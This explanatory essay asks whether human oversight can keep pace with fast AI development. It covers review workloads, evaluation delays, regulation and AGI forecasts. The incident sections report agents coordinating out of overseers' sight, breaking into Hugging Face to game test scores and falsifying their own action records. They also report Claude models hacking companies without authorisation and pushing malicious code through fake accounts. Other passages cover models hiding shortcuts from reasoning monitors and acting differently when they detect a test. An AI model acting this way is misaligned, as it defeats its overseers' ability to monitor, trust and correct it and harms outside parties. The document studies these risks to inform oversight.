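Code review is slower because somebody has to understand the code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) found that Google's engineers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code. If Anthropic's engineers had started with that workload in 2024 and kept reviewing at the same speed, the eightfold increase in their code by the second quarter of 2026 would have required about 26 hours of review a week. The 45-fold increase by the third quarter would have required 144 of the 168 hours in a week.

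In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of AI-written code was quickly exceeding what people could check thoroughly. OpenAI uses automated review to help close the gap. Anthropic also has Claude check proposed code changes, though Claude misses many bugs. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes.

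A human-review bottleneck is good for oversight because nothing gets through until a person has looked at it. But the delay gives the company a reason to stop requiring review. Even if the policy stays the same, reviewers can remove the bottleneck by reading less carefully.

### Tests and outside reviews

Testing before release has sometimes become shorter as models have improved. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, April 2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some newer models. One GPT-4 tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests can now cover more in a day than they could in 2023, but tests of how much a model helps people are still limited by how fast the participants work. The results of the randomised biology trial, for example, came out more than six months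 after the models it tested.

Outside reviews have had trouble keeping up with Anthropic's releases. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its findings on 12 March. By then, Anthropic had already sent METR a revised version. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview in April.

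The same thing happened in the autumn. On 5 November, METR published a judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but the judgement concerned the models of 15 July, 113 days earlier. That delay took away much of the early warning's value, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

Some of this delay comes from getting access rather than analysing evidence. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Evaluators who already work inside the company can start as soon as a new model exists. But the evidence they see can still be ambiguous. In its November assessment of research at Anthropic,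 METR reported that much of the evidence the company kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations.

A wider review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, also covers only a short period. It assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a one-month window.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

In the Hugging Face incident, noticing the problem took longer than investigating it. OpenAI had given agents tasks to do alone, without internet access. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a message asking others for a missing file. Soon agents were exchanging messages regularly, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. OpenAI says an internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know what it meant.

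The agents' activity crashed an internal software service on 4 July, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The team's repairs happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board. About 1,200 of them used it over the following days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score their test. Many had an impossible task and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

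The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and 68 days after the first message. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

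OpenAI already had a faster system that monitored written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding agents, but it was not using that system on the cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic for the next incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of exactly these kinds of behaviour after it knew what had happened.

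In another case, an outsider acted first. OpenAI agents began writing to a public wiki on 24 May, and a volunteer moderator noticed and started deleting their pages in June, SiliconANGLE reports. OpenAI said it had historically treated misbehaviour by its models mainly as a research question to discuss in publications. That helps explain how one team could see a warning sign in May without triggering a security response.

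Anthropic took even longer, about seven months, to find one of its own incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems without authorisation. The search missed a set of records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. These revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a broader search of 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

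Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block help with known chemical and biological weapons. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, an undetected gap of that length would span as much progress as about nine years at today's pace.

### Laws

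The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for companies that make such models took effect a year later. The Next Web reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

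Other parts have been delayed. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and policing, were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in *The National Law Review*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, eight months after the proposal and six days before the original deadline.

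Politicians can respond faster when they don't have to reach agreement. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents 71 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Chris Painter told the subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A hearing can supply that information, but it doesn't require a company to change anything.

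Some future decisions could take less time than the five years it took to make the AI Act enforceable, because a regulator that already has the power to inspect or restrict a model can act without a new law. Legislators could therefore do the slow work of granting these powers in advance, though they would have to guess which ones a regulator will need.

### What AI can speed up

Amdahl's law, which limits how much AI can speed up research, applies to reviews too. Suppose a 90-day review consists of 60 days of testing and reading and 30 days of arranging access, interviewing staff and agreeing on what to publish. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the review takes 36 days. But if AI progress also becomes ten times as fast, the developer makes about as much progress in those 36 days as it previously made in a year.

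The gains are largest where people would otherwise have to read huge amounts of text. In Anthropic's broader search, a simple first scan selected 9.2 million of the 481 million records, and Claude reviewed those. At ten minutes per record, one person would have needed more than 750 working years. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand extremely long records. They had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

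AI agents are also easier to watch than people. In their paper on measuring the automation of AI research, Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive records of their work and that companies can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more, but it also produces more work to check. If AI makes reviewers four times as fast while the amount of work rises eightfold, a company needs twice as many hours of review.

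Automated research could also improve oversight methods. The agents that closed 97% of the gap on Anthropic's supervision problem were doing safety research. Pachocki argues that safety and capability have generally advanced together. For example, developers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had built models that reason in writing. On this view, a company that stopped improving its models would also give up some tools for controlling them.

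Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are promising. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had hoped to explain the networks fully but found this difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the team would shift towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translation is proving easier than a full explanation, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

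### When danger speeds up more than protection

AI may help attackers more than defenders even if it speeds up the work of both. As a rough example, suppose it takes two years to design either a new virus or a vaccine against it, two more months to produce and release the virus, and 18 more months to vaccinate people. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 26 months to 4.4 for the virus and from 42 to 20.4 for the vaccine. People would wait about half as long for each vaccine, but an attacker could finish four more viruses while they wait. Protection that works against many viruses, such as better ventilation or a stockpile of masks, avoids this race if people prepare it early.

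Safety research may have a similar disadvantage within AI companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research is harder to speed up than capability research because it is harder to measure. A program can check whether code runs faster, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safer than it is. Pachocki notes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. The 97% result fits this pattern, because people had already worked out how to score the problem. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace with capability.

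Institutions are also slow because people have to learn what a technology does before they can decide what to do about it. Chan and colleagues expect this learning to speed up less than AI development. Faster AI progress could push governments into badly informed restrictions, but it could also make them take the problem more seriously.

People can partly choose the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt regard rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk, but argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people can speed up the applications that reduce that risk, such as tools for forecasting, negotiation and defence. Developing such a tool a few months earlier could matter a great deal if it then arrives before the threat. Their proposal is most convincing for software work, such as finding and fixing security flaws. It can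 do little to shorten the time needed to vaccinate a population, and it depends on companies devoting compute to protection that they could have used to improve their models.

### When people cannot judge the work

Fast oversight helps only if reviewers can tell safe behaviour from dangerous behaviour. At present they rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Developers usually reward the result without rewarding or penalising the reasoning, so training does not directly reward hiding anything there. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers.

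Researchers expected from the start that the ability to monitor models' reasoning might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called it a "new and fragile opportunity". OpenAI later found that models' reasoning was still generally easy to monitor. But in September 2026, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

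Pachocki gives three causes for the decline in developers' ability to monitor models' reasoning. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so the reasoning is no longer separate from text that training rewards or penalises. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing anything down. Estimates suggest that Astra can do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes with no written reasoning, so a monitor might have nothing to read for work of that length. Pachocki hopes that new methods can reverse some of the decline, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

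*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google staff accidentally applied an anti-shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought that the penalty had worked. This was one accidental run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models, but it is good evidence that training that affects the reasoning can hide a problem instead of fixing it.

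Records of what agents do can also become less trustworthy. During the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Rein thinks incidents have been easier to detect because today's agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour. Rein also wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

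A test in July 2026 shows how hard even a clear record is to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its developer to approve it (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). The institute says that no harm resulted. It had disclosed the incident by early September, and both it and Anthropic published analyses in October.

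The institute replayed the scenario for its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A test that only asked for the model's opinion would therefore have been misleading. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often in their output that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations predict good behaviour in tests, and they differ mainly in how the models would behave when they do not identify the situation as a test.

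More reviews of the same kind would not resolve this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish safety benchmark scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be, even over the next few months.

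Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report for METR in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capability rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

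The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning matters more than the verdict, because good safeguards might keep working on a stronger model, whereas an argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited weakens with every improvement. Evaluators have to make that argument again for each new model, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 took one to three months.

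## What forecasts say about dates

METR's argument that Anthropic's models pose little risk relies mostly on what those models cannot yet do, so it matters when they will be able to do it. Forecasts for very capable AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Much of that spread comes from real disagreement, but some comes from people using similar names for different achievements.

### Four milestones that forecasts mix up

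The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on automated coding. AI Futures (2025) defines an "automated coder" as a system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Later updates restate the test as whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A reader objected that no company will face this choice, so even the project's own forecasters might never agree on whether AI had passed the milestone. AI Futures acknowledges the weakness but has found no better definition.

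To fully automate AI research, AI systems must also choose the experiments and interpret the results. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives odds for a frontier model that can train its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI's "automated AI researcher" would work under human supervision, so the company could build it and still be years away from Clark's milestone.

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or beats experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project defines it as a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that can outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks,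 for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

No forecast below gives a date for when an AI system could threaten humanity, and none of these milestones marks that point. AI could help a state build a new weapon before it can run a research programme alone. It could also surpass experts at every desk job and still depend on people to run the power stations it needs.

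### The forecasts side by side

Most dates in the table are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that date as after it. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) use mathematical models. Readers of AI Futures quoted two of the other figures, one from the project's forecast page and one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are two of AI Futures' three forecasters.

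| Milestone | Date or probability | Forecaster | Made | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | Chan and colleagues | 2026 | Tentative extrapolation |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | AI Futures | April 2026 | Model plus judgement |
| Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Third forecaster at AI Futures | August 2026 | Model plus judgement |
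| Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | OpenAI | September 2026 | Company goal |
| Frontier model that can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Clark | May 2026 | Judgement from public evidence |
| 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | METR | February 2026 | Simple model |
| AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 (Kokotajlo) | AI Futures | August 2026 | Model plus judgement |
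| AGI | February 2033 | Metaculus | September 2026 | Users' predictions |
| AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Survey |

Several forecasts give dates in 2028, but they are not independent. Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to what company researchers expect, and nearly everyone relies on METR's time horizons. The extrapolation to months-long projects also assumes that the fast trend since 2024 will continue. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon in mid-2028 would be about 210 hours, or little more than a month's work.

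Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made its dates conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who expects a serious slowdown could accept the project's whole analysis and still predict later dates.

Clark argues that most AI research is methodical engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. AI is already good at much of this work, so it could improve itself without brilliant ideas, though more slowly than with them. The evidence includes a test in which AI systems fine-tune small models to do better on benchmarks. By April 2026, the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions professional researchers made. Clark gives only a 30% chance for 2027 because AI had not yet shown transformative creativity, although some results in mathematics were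 suggestive of it. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw.

METR's model, which Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours, has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It assumes that AI could do a quarter to a half of AI research tasks in January 2026 and that AI never quite takes over all of them. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of the research by 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A later date would require both that ideas quickly become harder to find and that better models automate little extra work. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026, but published estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold.

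### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets researchers test ideas much faster. But they soon run short of compute for experiments, so further improvements in coding help less and less.

In the second stage, AI catches up with humans in what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose good directions and learn the most from each experiment. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automated, how fast it improves after that, and how much a lack of compute slows research.

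In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The project defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best people by twice as much as those people outperform the median professional. In the fastest simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This requires taste to improve faster than good ideas run out, a condition much like *r* exceeding 1. In other simulations the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after companies add more compute.

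How fast taste improves is by far the most important input for this last part of the forecast. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1, on the forecasting model's own scale. The step from automated coder to superintelligence takes 1 year with Kokotajlo's value, and 1.75 years if Lifland's replaces it. Lifland has since raised his value to 2.3, partly because of an unpublished test in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on problems with checkable answers. AI usually does best on such problems, so the test may overstate Opus 5's taste on open-ended research.

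In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an automated coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. The project's August update lowered the estimated chance of very fast transitions by including the time needed to train each new model.

### What moves the date of automated coding

The original model uses an estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete, at 80% reliability, before a company no longer needs programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate in the spring was one working year, and Lifland's was 125 years. They disagree partly about how to count projects that many people work on at once. Lifland also thinks AI has to be more reliable to replace programmers.

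This 125-fold difference moves the model's date by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same difference would take seven doublings, or more than two and a half years. The model's delay is shorter mainly because its doublings are assumed to get faster as AI approaches human reliability. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose the 80% time horizon was one hour in February 2026, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, and the first doubling takes four months.

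| Each later doubling takes | Reaches one working year | Reaches 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 |
| The same time | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 10% more time than the one before | Spring 2032 | 2041 |

If doublings get faster, the required length hardly matters, but if they get slower, it makes a difference of nine years. Kwa found that this input alone could move the full model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Past data cannot show whether doublings will get faster or slower, because several curves fit the data about equally well.

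For this reason, the project now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is today's speed-up and *U* is the speed-up at which a company would no longer need programmers, then

months until an automated coder = d × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where *d* is the number of months in which the extra speed doubles. The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months from August 2026 and gives a date in spring 2028. In the full model the doublings get faster, and the same approach gives October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

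The present speed-up is hard to measure. If it were 1.2, the formula would give spring 2029. If it were 12, the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, an automated coder would be four months away, which probably means people overestimate the gain. The doubling time is uncertain too. Kokotajlo based it partly on two Anthropic surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one covered 130 people from the research teams, so part of the rise may come from asking different people.

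A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that they may have favoured values that fitted their existing views. Revenue is also a weak guide to capability, since a company can increase it by selling more of the same model.

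The dates are less precise than they look. Kokotajlo's overall median for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month after the median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI research is one of those tasks, so the order should be reversed. The gap means little because the plausible ranges cover years, but it is a good reason to ignore the months in these dates.

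### The case for much later dates

The experts who gave a median of 2050 belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the overall chance that it has arrived reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

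A stricter definition doesn't explain the gap between the panel's 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2028. The panel's system has to be affordable and on sale, but it only has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, while Kokotajlo's has to match the very best. The panellists also had to forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists, so their date is partly a forecast of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report of an early result after criticism of a similarly worded question, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

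The panel's shorter-range forecasts were too cautious. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model managed 1.5-hour tasks at that reliability. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to the trend. An expert can still defend 2050 by arguing that success on software tasks reveals little about other professions. Epoch AI's tests on its own office work support that argument.

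FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the timeline forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, also expected slower progress. It predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. The model behind the scenario gave medians of 2027 to 2028, so FutureSearch's prediction would put their arrival in the early 2030s. FutureSearch also cites "Actually making it work," the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's summary of what holds back coding agents.

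Reliability is a large part of that problem. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it expected AI to handle tasks that take people hours or days. A company can use a system that fails half the time if it can easily reject the failures, but it cannot dismiss its programmers while much of their work is hard to check.

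In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was mid-2032. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2085, partly because training data might run short and the forecasting model might contain unnoticed mistakes.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry or nonprofits. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps people program, then handles parts of research and finally runs the whole process.

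Their forecasts diverged after that. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many thought having the ideas would be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a field-changing idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to produce one. Eleven interviewees said compute might be a limit, and five said data might be.

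Sixteen of the 25 researchers expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so many took the danger seriously without being confident that explosive growth would happen.

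Company researchers have reasons to expect rapid progress, and academics have reasons to be skeptical of it. Company researchers see unreleased models and remember which supposed limits AI has already passed. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academics told Field and colleagues that their discipline rewards criticism, and that talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank.

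The sample cannot show how common any view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts, recommendations or an AI safety training programme. The interviews also took place before the rapid gains of early 2026, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

### How recent forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how automated research might lead to superintelligence. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that such a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

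The authors now estimate that AI is progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They consider the "Coding Automation" section, on early 2026, very accurate. The scenario was also roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. But it had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened, and it assumed leading American companies would be more secure than they are. The authors' largest error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in one public survey.

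Because they grade their own work, their choice of measures matters. They put the pace at about 65% in the spring. The August figure is higher partly because they dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and compute, so not all of the increase reflects faster progress. In the discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of them suggested that the public survey shouldn't have counted either, since AI doesn't advance faster when more people worry about it. Dropping the survey would be reasonable, but it would also make the scenario look more accurate.

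The project's dates have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, mostly because the old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before full automation. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. The December change came more from correcting the model than from new evidence about AI, so the dates may still jump even as the data improve.

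Ajeya Cotra's forecast became outdated much faster. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval of roughly 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. It solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and raised the estimate to more than 100 hours.

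Models had probably passed a time horizon of 24 hours by the summer, but METR could no longer confirm this because its tests are unreliable above 16 hours. The expert panel predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, but METR had already reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

Cotra also suggests that the time horizon may stop being a useful measure on very long tasks. Ten people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one small program, but most year-long software projects consist of many shorter pieces. If AI agents can both manage such projects and complete the pieces, an 80-hour time horizon might be enough for projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a project well requires understanding the whole. If it works even partly, Lifland's requirement of 125 working years is far too strict.

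In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate its own research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told Cotra this seemed a bit high. It hasn't happened, but events with a 10% chance usually don't, so this is only weak evidence of whether 10% was right.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

The same problem is far worse for forecasts of catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a disaster that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

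| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale. The median expert considers such smaller disasters much more likely, and gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

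These are not probabilities of an existential catastrophe. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of the population, so most events that count here might not be existential. But the question leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

Capability forecasts can be tested within months, as Cotra's were, but forecasts of catastrophe may never get a useful test. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 5%, with the risk spread evenly over the years. Ten years without a catastrophe would shift the odds of which expert is right by less than 2%. If both started out equally credible, the first would then have about a 50.4% chance of being right.

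Forecasters' accuracy on other questions doesn't show whom to trust either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked their answers to 38 short-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Even if one group had clearly won, that would have been weak evidence that its forecasts of catastrophe were better, because predicting a benchmark score two years ahead requires different knowledge from predicting whether people can keep control of a system that nobody has built. A forecast of catastrophe also has to predict how governments and companies will respond to the danger, and their response may depend partly on the forecast itself.

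## Slowing development so that oversight can keep up

The last premise of the argument is that nobody slows AI development down enough for oversight to catch up. Companies have already slowed down a little. In 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. Whether they will slow down enough depends on how much time oversight needs and whether competitors can be persuaded to wait too.

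Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. It is milder than a pause, in which companies stop training more capable models.

### Who asked for a slowdown

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By early August, the statement had 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever (Willison,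 2026).

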